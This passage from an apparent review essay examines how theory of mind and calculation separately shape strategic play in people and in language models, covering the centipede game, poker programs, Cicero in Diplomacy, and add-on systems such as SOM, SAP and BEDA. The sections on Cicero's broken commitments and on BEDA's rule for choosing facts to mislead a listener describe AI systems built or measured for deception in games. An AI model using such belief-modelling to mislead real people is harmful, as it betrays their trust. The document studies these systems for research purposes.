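A student's depth of reasoning in the undercutting games therefore did not help predict their depth in the guessing games. Even the students' ranking did not carry over. If Anne reasoned more deeply than Bob in one family of games, Bob was slightly more likely than Anne to reason more deeply in the other.

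Some of this instability may come from the measurement. Only 14 percent of choices in the guessing games exactly matched any level's prediction, so the researchers had to infer most levels from approximate matches. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, 49 percent matched exactly. Its participants had first read much longer instructions and passed a test in working out best responses, and Georganas and colleagues suspect that this preparation prompted them to reason in levels. If so, depth of reasoning depends partly on how an experimenter introduces the game.

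*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) proposes a model in which a player acts as if weighing the effort of another step of reasoning, which depends on ability, against its benefit, which depends on the payoffs. The same person could therefore reason more deeply when more money is at stake. The model includes the player's belief about the opponent's limits as a separate factor.

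Before playing, the students took five short tests, including an IQ quiz, a memory test and a theory-of-mind test in which they named the emotion in photographs of eyes. In the undercutting games, students whose play looked like level 0 or level 1 scored lower on the eye test than those at level 2. In the guessing games, eye-test scores had no relation to level (p = 0.93). Of the five tests, only the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers, predicted expected earnings across all ten games. Some students reasoned more deeply in the undercutting games when told that their opponent had the highest quiz score in the room, but none of the tests predicted which students would.

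The eye test and the children's stories are both called theory-of-mind tests, but they measure somewhat different things. Fe and colleagues report that adults' scores on the two kinds of test correlate at 0.34 to 0.46, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

### Chess players and the centipede game

Good chess players are practiced at looking ahead, so they are a natural group for testing whether calculation is enough. Two teams of economists had them play the centipede game and got very different results. In this game, two players, White and Black, take turns choosing to stop or pass, and the total payout doubles with every pass. The payoffs in *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) were as follows, in dollars.

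| Game ends | White gets | Black gets |
|---|---|---|
| White stops at move 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Black stops at move 2 | 2 | 8 |
| White stops at move 3 | 16 | 4 |
| Black stops at move 4 | 8 | 32 |
| White stops at move 5 | 64 | 16 |
| Black stops at move 6 | 32 | 128 |
| Nobody stops | 256 | 64 |

Backward induction solves a game by reasoning from the last move back to the first. In this game, White and Black take turns choosing whether to stop or pass. At the last move, Black would rather stop and take 128 dollars than pass and get 64. Expecting this, White would rather stop at move 5 with 64 dollars than pass and end up with 32. The same argument applies at each earlier move, so White should stop immediately and take 4 dollars, although both players would do much better if they kept passing for a while.

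But suppose White thinks Black might pass. If White passes and Black stops, White gets 2 dollars. If Black passes too, White can stop at move 3 and take 16 dollars. So passing is better for White whenever the chance that Black passes is more than one in seven, and White can understand the backward argument perfectly and still be right to pass.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69 percent of highly ranked chess players stopped the centipede game at once, and that every grandmaster did. According to the tutorial *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?*, only 7.5 percent of students in the same study stopped at once. Skill at backward induction probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Levitt and colleagues note that the chess players stopped less often when they faced students in the laboratory. Their ability to calculate can't have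 changed, so presumably their expectations of their opponents had.

Levitt and colleagues then recruited 206 chess players at two American tournaments. The player who moved first stopped at the first move in only 3.9 percent of the games, and none of the 16 grandmasters in that role did so.

The same players also played Race to 100, which doesn't require predicting the opponent. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins. The second player can always bring the total to 10, then 20, and so on to 100, whatever the first player does. Nearly 60 percent of the chess players found this solution. None of those who played it perfectly stopped at the first move of the centipede game. They passed at almost 84 percent of their opportunities, about the same rate as players who had shown no skill at Race to 100. Among these chess players,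 skill at backward induction didn't predict play in the centipede game.

The reason the two teams got such different results is still unclear. Palacios-Huerta and Volij credit the players' rationality and their judgment of the opponent's. Levitt and colleagues consider the centipede game a poor test of backward induction, because a player may pass out of fairness, out of reluctance to waste the larger sums, or in the belief that others will pass. Players in the first study knew they faced another chess player, while those in the second knew only that their opponent was someone in another room, though they probably assumed it was a chess player. Since a one-in-seven chance that the opponent will pass is enough to justify passing, even a slight difference in expectations could have changed many first moves, and neither team's results rule this out.

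Even skill at calculation transferred unevenly. Levitt and colleagues changed their game slightly so that players could add numbers from 1 to 10, which let the first player win by starting with 1 and then reaching 12, 23 and so on. The change considerably affected how well the chess players did.

### Understanding an opponent without sympathy

Fe and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that theory of mind has little or no relation to altruism, empathy or reciprocity. They treat it as a skill that a person can use for any purpose. In one study they cite, three- to eight-year-olds with better theory of mind lied more. In another, adults with better theory of mind cooperated less and earned more in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

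Some evidence suggests that people can learn to use perspective-taking in bargaining. Fe and colleagues describe an experiment by Ashraf and others in which a training program improved adolescents' negotiating skills. The program included training in understanding other people's perspectives, but it had other parts too, so the gain can't be credited to perspective-taking alone.

### From people to language models

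A theory-of-mind score weakly predicts how a person will play some games and has almost no predictive value for others. It can also help predict social skills outside the laboratory. In a British study that followed thousands of children into adulthood, Fe and colleagues found that those who were better at recognizing emotions in photographs of faces at age eight had better social skills as young adults, with cognitive ability held constant.

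Researchers can draw wide conclusions from a test as narrow as naming the emotions in 24 photographs because people are built alike, develop in broadly the same way and learn from similar experience. They can therefore use what they know about other children to interpret one child's score. Davies listed a shared mental architecture among the assumptions of neuropsychology, and ordinary testing relies on a similar one. A language model learned from text, which may have included the test stories and their answers. It may give the same answer as a child for a different reason, and a score that predicts a child's behavior may not predict the model's.

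In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested people and language models on the same games. In one, the player is an employee who repeatedly chooses to work or shirk, while an employer, played by a computer program, chooses whether to inspect. The 67 human players' choices best fitted a model in which the player considers how their own moves will change the employer's. GPT-5 earned about as much as the people, but Sohail and colleagues note that identical choices can come from different reasoning.

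They also had three other models predict the employer's next move before choosing their own. All three earned more this way, and Gemini 2.0 Flash increased its average payoff by more than half, even though its predictions were right less often than a coin toss would have been. Gemini's gain could not have been inferred from the accuracy of its predictions, so the relationship between predicting and playing has to be measured in models too.

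## Game programs built with separate parts for planning and talking

Because people who build game programs choose which parts to include, these programs are the easiest place to see whether calculation, opponent modeling and persuasion can be built separately, and what happens when one is missing.

### Poker without a model of the opponent

A good poker player has to bluff at the right rate. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a player bets another 100. The opponent must pay 100 to win 200, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. At that rate, calling and folding give the same result on average, whoever the opponent is. The rate follows from the rules and the size of the bet.

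Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus plays this kind of strategy against a single opponent, and their later program Pluribus plays at tables of six. Both outplayed professionals without modeling their particular opponents. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) counts such poker programs among the successes of self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself.

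A simple method called hedge shows how self-play finds an equilibrium. After each round, the program works out what every possible action would have earned on average so far, and chooses the better ones more often. Suppose in rock-paper-scissors, rock would have earned 0.2 a round, paper 0 and scissors −0.2. Hedge gives each action a weight of e^(Q/κ), where Q is the action's average earnings and κ sets how strongly the program reacts. With κ at 0.2, it plays rock 67 percent of the time, paper 24 percent and scissors 9 percent. Paper then does well for its copy, which learns the same way, so the first program has to adjust again. The strategies keep moving, but the probability of each action, averaged over all rounds, approaches one third. During play, search repeats this kind of calculation for the position reached, which is much smaller than the whole game.

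The minimax guarantee covers the two-player poker that Libratus plays but not the six-player poker that Pluribus plays, though self-play worked for Pluribus too. Bakhtin and colleagues describe six-player poker as highly adversarial, and players with little to gain from cooperating don't much need to know how the others usually cooperate.

### Diplomacy without messages

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centers on a map. A player who holds a majority wins. All players choose their orders at the same time. A unit can support the move of any other unit, including another player's, so a player who cooperates with nobody makes little progress. Players normally negotiate before each turn, but their promises aren't binding. In the "no-press" version they can't exchange messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

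An earlier program, DORA, learned no-press Diplomacy by self-play, without any human games. It became superhuman at a two-player version, but in the full game it did very well against copies of itself and poorly against other agents. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that there may be arbitrarily many workable conventions for cooperating, of which people use only a few, and that a program could not work out which few even with unlimited computing power. Programs trained only to imitate people learn the conventions but play worse than the people they imitate. So neither calculation nor a model of human players was enough alone.

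The planner in Diplodocus, a program by Bakhtin and colleagues, maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for departing from what a human player would probably do. Once the search has run long enough, the probability of a move is proportional to τ · e^(Q/λ), where τ is how often people would choose it, Q is its expected score and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose move A 90 percent of the time and move B 10 percent, and B's expected score is 0.2 higher. The planner chooses B 12 percent of the time with λ at 1, 45 percent with λ at 0.1, and almost always with λ at 0.02.

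To predict the other players' moves, Diplodocus draws each player's λ at random from a range, so some modeled opponents follow human habit closely and others mostly pursue their score. It uses a low λ for its own moves, so it plays close to a best response to a population of roughly human players. This is a form of opponent modeling, although it describes how people tend to play rather than how a particular opponent plays.

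In a tournament of 200 games of no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot talk to each other, 62 people took part, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. They also ranked first and third among all participants by Elo, a rating system based on results against rated opponents. So a program can play Diplomacy at a very high level when no player can talk.

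### How Cicero plans and talks

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, plays the full game and negotiates in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) introduces it as the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in Diplomacy, and describes a language model joined to a planner. On each turn, Cicero goes through roughly these steps:

1. It predicts what every player will do, using the board and the conversations so far. A player who has just promised to leave Burgundy is less likely to move there.
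2. Its planner looks for moves that do well against these predictions, while staying close to how people play, as Diplodocus does.
3. The chosen moves become its "intents". France, for example, might settle on sending a fleet to Portugal and an army to Marseilles.
4. A language model writes a message that fits those intents.
5. Filters discard messages that make no sense or don't suit the plan.

The replies then change the predictions, and the cycle repeats. The planning part models the opponents and selects the plan, which the language model puts into words.

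Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game. This result can't be compared directly with Diplodocus's, because the players and the games were different. It also doesn't show how much of Cicero's score came from its messages, since a strong planner with dull messages might have done as well.

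### How much the talking contributed

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the contributions of planning and talking. They first had Cicero play 180 games against itself, in which only three of the seven powers could send messages. In 60 games the three wrote normally, in 60 only the content about moves and other game actions got through, and in 60 they sent random messages from old games.

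The content of the messages made little difference. The best condition, in which only game actions got through, gained 0.2 more supply centers than random messages did, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. But the experiment can't rule out a gain of 0.9, which would be considerable because an average power holds only about 4.9 of the 34 centers. All the players were copies of one program, and copies probably have less to negotiate about than strangers do.

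Wongkamjan and colleagues then recruited people from Diplomacy forums for 24 games against Cicero. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Players had ten minutes per turn and knew that bots were playing. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It would have won about 14 if every seat had been equally likely to win, because it held 99 of the 168 seats. The gap in supply centers between people and Cicero varied by country. As Austria, people finished with 1.0 centers on average and Cicero with 7.9, but as Italy the averages were 3.9 and 4.1.

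To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before anyone spoke, and recorded Cicero's intents at the same point. If Germany planned to move to the North Sea, England suggested Sweden, and Germany's final order was Sweden, they counted this as persuasion by England. A parser, a program that turns sentences into a structured record of the moves they mention, found the suggestions automatically. It also found broken commitments, in which a player agreed to a move and then did something else.

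| Sender and receiver | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People and Cicero both tried to persuade in roughly 8 percent of their messages, but people succeeded with other people about twice as often as Cicero did. This measurement is fairly sound, since 81 percent of the successes that the parser reported in a checked sample were real. Only 51 percent of the broken commitments it reported were real. The parser sometimes wrongly extracted a move from a short reply such as "Sure", which could make players who write more casually look less honest. The differences in the last column are therefore weak evidence that people deceive more than Cicero does.

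The players' own labels are better evidence for that. Players marked about 5 percent of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 of roughly 5,150), and about 2 percent of their messages to one another (45 of roughly 2,280). Cicero did not label its messages, but players suspected a lie in 14.4 percent of them, twice the rate for messages from people. Players were poor at detecting lies and recognized only five of those that other people told them.

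Players were already fairly good at picking out the bots after one turn and got better as the game went on. They may therefore have rejected a suggestion because it came from a bot, even if the same words from a person would have worked. Cicero's low success rate at persuading players thus reflects both how well it argues and how much they trust it.

With that caveat, Cicero did better than its human opponents on supply centers, and they did better at persuasion. This would be a double dissociation between calculation and persuasion if supply centers measured only calculation, but modeling and persuasion may contribute to them as well. Wongkamjan and colleagues outline a cleaner experiment of five to ten games, which would restrict Cicero's messages to game actions and test whether it still beats people as often. They also list limits of the study they ran. It had only 24 fast games and an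 uneven spread of countries, and its detector looked back only one message, so it missed agreements reached over a longer conversation.

### Adding a component to a language model

An easier approach is to add one part to an existing language model. Comparing the model with and without that part resembles a substitution test.

*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit opponent model to GPT-4o. After each move by an opponent, GPT-4o writes down possible reasons for the move. The system collects these explanations in a graph that links what the opponent could see to what it may have believed, and then to what it did. To predict the opponent's next move, GPT-4o works through the graph link by link, using examples of earlier reasoning that led to correct predictions.

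*Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) mainly adds calculation. Its system, SAP, plays MicroRTS, a small war game in which each side gathers resources, builds units and attacks. The language model Qwen2.5-72B watches the opponent and describes its strategy by six features, such as how many workers gather resources and whether it attacks early. A small neural network, trained on 900 results of strategies played against each other, then estimates which strategy is most likely to beat it. Qwen turns that strategy into a plan, using tips written by the researchers.

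*BEDA* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds a model of what the listener believes. Two small trained networks read the conversation and estimate which facts are true and which of them the listener knows. A rule then selects true facts that the listener doesn't know if the goal is to mislead, or facts that both parties know if the goal is to cooperate. The unchanged language model writes the message.

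| System | Game | Measure | Without the addition | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOM | Guess 80% of the group's average | Rounds won | 8% | 53% |
| SOM | Auction for water | Rounds survived, out of 10 | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| SAP | MicroRTS | Games won against fixed strategies | 31% | 92.5% |
| BEDA | Keeper misleads a burglar | Burglars misled, average of seven models | 57% | 68% |
| BEDA | Find the friend two players share (GPT-4) | Success | 75% | 82.5% |

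These gains come from different comparisons, and some of the comparisons are fairer than others.

Plain GPT-4o is a weak opponent modeler only when it answers without reasoning first, which partly explains SOM's large gain in the guessing game. Asking it to reason step by step raised its share of rounds won from 8 to 35 percent, and prompting it to use level-k reasoning raised it to 45 percent. SOM won 53 percent, 8 points more than the best rival, over ten short games against each kind of opponent. SOM also used more computation. The plain model processed about 4,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) per game and level-k reasoning about 25,000, while SOM processed about 36,000 with a finished graph and 97,000 while building one.

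Cao and colleagues also added SOM's parts one at a time. A fixed graph that linked observations directly to actions had an average prediction error of 30.4 percent and won 19 percent of rounds. Adding guesses about the opponent's intermediate reasoning cut the error only to 27.1 percent but raised the win rate to 51 percent. The closest number wins, so small errors may matter a great deal. The extra reasoning may also have helped GPT-4o choose its own number, so the gain may not have come entirely from better opponent modeling.

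In a further experiment, the researchers gave the opponent model that GPT-4o had built to a much smaller language model, LLaMA-3-8B. This is close to a substitution test with a ready-made belief. The smaller model's prediction error fell from 76.1 to 45.8 percent, and the share of rounds it won rose from 7 to 31 percent. GPT-4o won 61 percent with the same kind of help. The smaller model still predicted less accurately than GPT-4o, so the remaining gap in wins could come from how it read the opponent model as well as from how it used its predictions.

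For MicroRTS, the table compares SAP with the same language model given the researchers' tips. This is fairer than a comparison with the bare model, since SAP has the tips too. The 85 percent improvement reported in Xu and colleagues' abstract is less fair. It compares average win rates of 97 percent for SAP and 52 percent for the weaker player, but the weaker player's average includes its games against SAP, all of which it lost, while SAP never played itself. Against the four kinds of opponent that both faced, SAP averaged 96 percent and the weaker player 65 percent.

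SAP's win rate fell from 92.5 to 85.3 percent when the researchers removed the network that picks the best response and left Qwen to think of one itself. It fell to 55 percent when they removed the tips. Human knowledge about how to carry out a strategy therefore raised the win rate about five times as much as the added calculation did. The researchers did not test a version that left out recognizing the opponent's strategy, so the value of that part is unknown. But when they supplied the opponent's true strategy, the network's chosen reply won 93.3 percent of games against strategies it had not trained on, compared with 95 percent for the whole system, which had to recognize them. The need to recognize the opponent's strategy apparently did not limit SAP's performance in this small game.

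BEDA has the best control of the three, because Li and colleagues also tested it with random beliefs in place of estimated ones. In the keeper game, a homeowner tries to get a burglar to open the wrong one of two containers. Averaged over seven language models, the keeper succeeded 56.9 percent of the time with no beliefs added to the prompt, 58.8 percent with random beliefs and 68.3 percent with estimated ones. Most of the gain therefore depends on the beliefs being largely accurate, rather than on the longer prompt.

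In the friend-finding game, random beliefs cut GPT-4o-mini's success from 68.8 to 33.3 percent, which suggests that it relied on whatever beliefs it was given. Random beliefs had no effect on GPT-4, but estimated beliefs helped it. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with BEDA than without it.

Estimating the listener's beliefs brought little improvement in an earlier system, MindDial, which passes all its estimates to the language model without a rule for using them. MindDial raised GPT-4's success in the friend-finding game by one point, compared with 7.5 for BEDA. BEDA's larger gain may come from its rule or from better estimates, since the two systems estimate beliefs differently.

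The researchers gave BEDA considerable help, though, by listing the facts that might matter, so that its networks only had to judge each one, and by training the networks on example conversations from the same kind of game. The networks were about 90 percent accurate in the two games above and 74 percent accurate in a negotiation over camping supplies, where the parties had both shared and opposed interests. The listeners were also language models, so the results don't show that BEDA would mislead people.

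### What a designed division can establish

These programs show that strategic skill can be divided into separate parts, but not that a single trained network divides it this way. Cicero's planner was designed to pass a list of moves to its language model, and BEDA's estimators to pass a list of facts to BEDA's language model. A network trained in the ordinary way doesn't have to keep its prediction of an opponent separate from its choice of move.

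The programs also divide these abilities differently. Diplodocus and Cicero model other players inside the planner. BEDA does so in the part that selects what to say, and in SAP one language model both recognizes the opponent's strategy and writes the plan. The designs therefore don't point to a single natural boundary between the abilities, if one exists.

Even a clear gain from an added part has two possible explanations. GPT-4o may have had no useful estimate of its opponents until SOM made it build one, or it may have had one but failed to act on it until SOM made it explicit. Comparing the unaided model's predictions with its play, as Riemer and colleagues do, would help distinguish these explanations.

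## Behavioral experiments: do language models act on their own predictions?

A language model may lose a game because it misjudged its opponent, or because it judged the opponent correctly but chose a move that did not follow from that judgment. The final score does not show which happened, so Riemer and colleagues asked the same models both to play and to predict their opponents' moves.

### Predicting rock without playing paper

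Their measure of literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent's behavior, is a loss:

loss = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

Here a₁ to a_T are the opponent's actual moves over T rounds, and â₁ to â_T are the predicted ones. The function φ converts moves into whatever the tester cares about, such as the intentions behind them, and D measures how much the results for the actual and predicted moves differ. In the experiments, φ leaves the moves unchanged and D is the percentage of wrong predictions.

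Their measure of functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to another agent, is regret:

regret = (r*₁ − r₁) + … + (r*_T − r_T)

In round t the model earned r_t, and the best possible player would have earned r*_t against the same opponent. The regret formula doesn't include predictions, so an agent can have zero regret without making any. To connect the two measures, the researchers also computed the regret of a player who always best-responds to the model's predictions.

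In the main experiment, the opponent threw the same shape in all 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The model saw the rules and the record of every earlier round. The researchers got its move by measuring how likely it was to continue the text with each option. They got its prediction the same way, using an unfinished sentence about the opponent's choice.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
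|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.056 | 0.973 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

A player who throws at random has a regret of 1 per round, so Llama-2 70B, which fell 97 points short of perfect play over 100 rounds, did hardly better than chance. Acting on its own predictions would have left it about 5 points short. Only 3.2 percent of those predictions were wrong, and acting on a wrong one leads to a tie or a loss, which scores 1 or 2 points less than a win, or 1.5 less on average. The expected regret is therefore 0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048 a round.

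The simple learning program keeps a table of what each throw has earned and tries throws it has little data on. It predicts the opponent's next move by counting past moves. It started without the payoffs and still fell only about 8 points short of perfect play.

Mixing evenly is the equilibrium strategy and can't be exploited. But Riemer and colleagues argue that language models will mostly deal with people and imperfect programs, so a strategy designed for the worst possible opponent ignores what they could learn about the actual one. It is also doubtful that Llama-2 70B was playing safe on purpose, since a model that couldn't predict the next word at all would produce the same even mixture.

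The high prediction scores may also come from continuing a pattern in the text rather than modeling the other player. After fifty lines in which the other player chose rock, "rock" is the obvious next word, whether or not there is a player. The Llama-2 results fit this explanation. The "Chat" versions, which Meta trained further to follow instructions, predicted slightly worse than the plain versions and played slightly better. Riemer and colleagues suggest that this training moves a model away from continuing text and toward making decisions. They define theory of mind by behavior, so how a model arrives at a correct prediction doesn't matter to them. But if a model predicts by continuing a pattern, it may never be able to use that prediction as a reason for choosing a move.

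### Asking in other ways

The researchers then tried several other prompts on Mixtral, again in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who never changed its throw.

| How Mixtral was prompted | Correct predictions | Regret if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Answer a question | 59.6% | 0.606 | 0.881 |
| Reason step by step, then answer | 33.5% | 0.998 | 0.648 |
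| Predict by continuing the text, then choose a move | 92.0% | 0.119 | 0.643 |

When Mixtral reasoned step by step, its predictions were no better than guesses, even though the opponent had done the same thing every time. Yet it played better than it could have by acting on those predictions. The very large gap between predicting and playing therefore depends on how the researchers obtained the predictions. Mixtral doesn't seem to have had one stable prediction that it then ignored.

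The last row is a version of the substitution test, because the researchers put Mixtral's own prediction into the prompt for its move. The prediction was right 92 percent of the time, and finding the best reply to a known throw takes almost no calculation. Yet Mixtral's regret was more than five times what it would have been if it had played the best reply to its prediction.

A stricter test used a newer model, Llama-3 70B. The researchers called the three options J, F and B so that the model couldn't rely on having read that paper beats rock, and in some versions they told it the move its opponent was about to make. A player who knows that move should have no regret. Llama-3's regret was 0.444 when it simply answered a question, 0.238 when it was told the opponent's move, and 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximizing its reward. The simple learning program had a regret of 0.083 without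 being given the opponent's move or the payoffs.

Removing the payoff rules from that last prompt lowered Llama-3's regret to 0.103. Removing the record of earlier rounds instead raised it to 1.275, worse than random play, even though the prompt still included the rules and the opponent's next move. Llama-3 apparently relied on which moves had won before and could barely work out a reply from the rules. In this game at least, its weakness was in calculation, since giving it the opponent's next move didn't fix the problem.

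The same models also played two games with different incentives. In the battle of the sexes, players score only if they choose the same option, which gives 10 points to the player who prefers it and 7 to the other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 8 points and mutual defection gives each 5, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. When told the opponent's move, Llama-3 had a regret of 1.343 per round in the first game and 0.839 in the second, compared with 0.211 and 0.086 for the learning program. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Llama-3's regret in the prisoner's dilemma from 0.996 to 0.892 but raised it in the battle of the sexes from 1.391 to 2.475.

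The prisoner's dilemma result is the weakest evidence of a failure to adapt. Against an opponent who never changes its move, defecting gives a payoff of 10 instead of 8 if the opponent cooperates, and 5 instead of 0 if it defects. Defecting is better either way, so a player doesn't need to predict the opponent's move, and some of the models' regret may come from a preference for cooperating. Riemer and colleagues included different kinds of games partly to rule out generosity as the general explanation, and generosity can't explain why a model fails to throw paper against an opponent who always throws rock.

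### A model that plays better than it predicts

One of the models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1, was a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Against an opponent who always made the same throw, its regret was 0.074 per round, slightly less than the learning program's. But it predicted only 63.7 percent of the throws correctly, and if it had acted on those predictions, its regret would have been 0.544 per round.

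Riemer and colleagues call this puzzling and ask whether training models to reason weakens their ability to predict. Another explanation is that the model simply repeated the throw that was winning, like a player who keeps a running average of what each throw has earned. Changing the payoffs mid-game would help decide between these explanations.

The model was much less reliable against opponents that reacted to its moves in the style of tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. In rock-paper-scissors its regret rose to 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the learning program, and it correctly predicted only 38.6 percent of the throws. In the prisoner's dilemma it correctly predicted 88.9 percent of the opponent's moves but still had a regret of 4.789, compared with 0.248 for the program. In the battle of the sexes, however, its regret was just 0.045, about a tenth of the program's.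 Training in reasoning therefore seems to have solved the problem of playing against opponents that never change, but not the general problem of adapting.

### One decision, with the opponent described

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli reached a much more favorable conclusion. They tested eight models, including the reasoning models o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (in "thinking" mode) and DeepSeek R1, on games that each consisted of a single decision. Their first set of experiments was the substitution test described earlier, in which researchers tell the model how many steps of reasoning its opponent uses.

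Two of the games were the 11–20 money request game and the beauty contest. In the beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction p of the average wins. If p is two thirds and people who don't think strategically average 50, someone one step ahead of them picks 33.3, someone two steps ahead picks 22.2, and someone three steps ahead picks 14.8. In general, someone k steps ahead picks 50 × pᵏ. The researchers accepted answers within 5 percent of the exact one, so for three steps, anything from about 14.1 to 15.6 was correct.

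Both games are famous, so a model could have learned the answers from textbooks. The researchers therefore made up a third game, which had no story and no published analysis. One player picks a row from A to F, the other picks a column from K to P, and a table gives the payoffs. In every cell, both players receive the same payoff.

A model can solve the game only by working through the table. If the opponent picks a column at random, the best row is C, which averages about 64. The best reply to C is column N (81), the best reply to N is row D (82), the best reply to D is column P (92), and the best reply to P is row F (94). Neither player then wants to change, so row F with column P is an equilibrium. Starting with an opponent who picks a row at random leads to a different equilibrium. The best column is then K, and the best replies after that are, in order, row B, column O, row E, column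 M and row A. Row A with column M gives both players 96.

Most models picked the correct best response even several steps deep, and the reasoning models did so clearly more often than the others. The models did worst in the beauty contest, which Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli attribute mainly to mistakes in decimal arithmetic. Accepting answers within 10 percent instead of 5 often raised the scores considerably, and the two games that use whole numbers did not show this weakness. Longer answers were not more accurate. An arithmetic mistake is still a failure of calculation, but a calculator would fix it, whereas that wouldn't have helped Llama-3 choose a reply to a move it already knew.

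The researchers then only named the opponents in the prompt and let the models form their own beliefs about them. The table shows the most common number of reasoning steps implied by each model's choice in the beauty contest. "Equilibrium" means the model followed the reasoning to its end, where everyone picks zero.

| Model | Against a human | Against another language model | Against an expert | Against itself |
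|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 2 | 4 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 3 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | Equilibrium | 5 | Equilibrium |

Some models explained that a language model trained on human writing would probably reason one step further than people do, so they should go further still. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode reasoned past its final answer and then came back to it in 37 percent of runs, and o3 did so in 21 percent. These models could have gone deeper, but held back because they didn't expect their opponents to reason so far. The prompt only described these opponents, so the experiment shows that the models' choices fit their beliefs about other players but not whether those beliefs were accurate.

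### Rules of thumb

When the models weren't told how far the opponent would reason in the 11–20 game, several stopped following the endless chain of best replies and mentioned equilibrium instead. The equilibrium requires randomizing, but the models' choices were nearly always limited to one number or a few. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0.25 to 0.75 made no meaningful difference.

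Other models used a simple rule instead of the equilibrium strategy, such as taking the lowest or highest number available, so 11, 19 and 20 were common choices. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli consider these rules different from known human biases. The rules are also easy to exploit. A player who always asks for 17 loses nothing in a single game, but an opponent who notices the pattern can ask for 16 and collect 36 shekels each time.

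The newer models made a fixed choice where the equilibrium was to mix, whereas Llama-2 70B mixed its throws evenly when one fixed reply would have won nearly every round.

Some of the evidence for these rules comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not describe how they reached an answer. The researchers acknowledge this and report that asking for the reasoning changed the implied depth only slightly.

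### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain the gap between their results. The models in the later experiment were mostly newer, and several had been trained to reason. They made one decision, instead of the 100 made in the earlier experiment. In the clearest successes, they read a description of the opponent, whereas the earlier models had to infer the opponent's habits from a record of play.

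Researchers have tested the effect of model type most directly. Reasoning models did better than other models in one-shot games. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the distilled Qwen model closed the gap against an unchanging opponent but not against one that copied its moves. When answering a question, the older Llama-3 had less than half the regret of Llama-2 70B, so models had improved even without reasoning training.

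Telling the model what the opponent will do has a smaller effect. It roughly halved Llama-3's regret in rock-paper-scissors, but Llama-3 still did worse than the learning program. So, at least in that model, having to infer the opponent's behavior can explain only part of the gap.

The effect of repetition is less clear. Removing the record of earlier rounds made Llama-3 much worse at rock-paper-scissors but better at the prisoner's dilemma, where its regret fell from 0.767 to 0.206, so a long record can evidently help or distract. But this experiment only changed the prompt within a repeated game, and neither team tested the same models in both single-decision and repeated designs. A cleaner test would have o3 play 100 rounds against an opponent it has to work out for itself, and have Llama-2 70B make a single decision against an opponent described in the prompt.

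### Inferring a player's reasoning from its choices

Sohail and colleagues come close to the first half of that test, with GPT-5 instead of o3. Their players repeatedly faced a program whose depth of reasoning they had to infer. In the game between an employee and an inspecting employer, the researchers fitted the choices to three mathematical descriptions of a player:

- A reinforcement learner repeats what has paid off and has no picture of the opponent.
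- A fictitious player estimates how often the opponent makes each choice and plays the best reply.
- An influence player also considers how its own choices will change what the opponent does.

The learning rule that best predicts a player's choices, after a penalty for complexity, is taken as evidence of how the player reasons. Influence play best fit GPT-5's choices, as it did people's. GPT-4.1 looked like a reinforcement learner when it only had to choose, but like an influence player when it first had to predict the employer's move. When DeepSeek's chat model had to predict first, its best fit changed from reinforcement learning to fictitious play.

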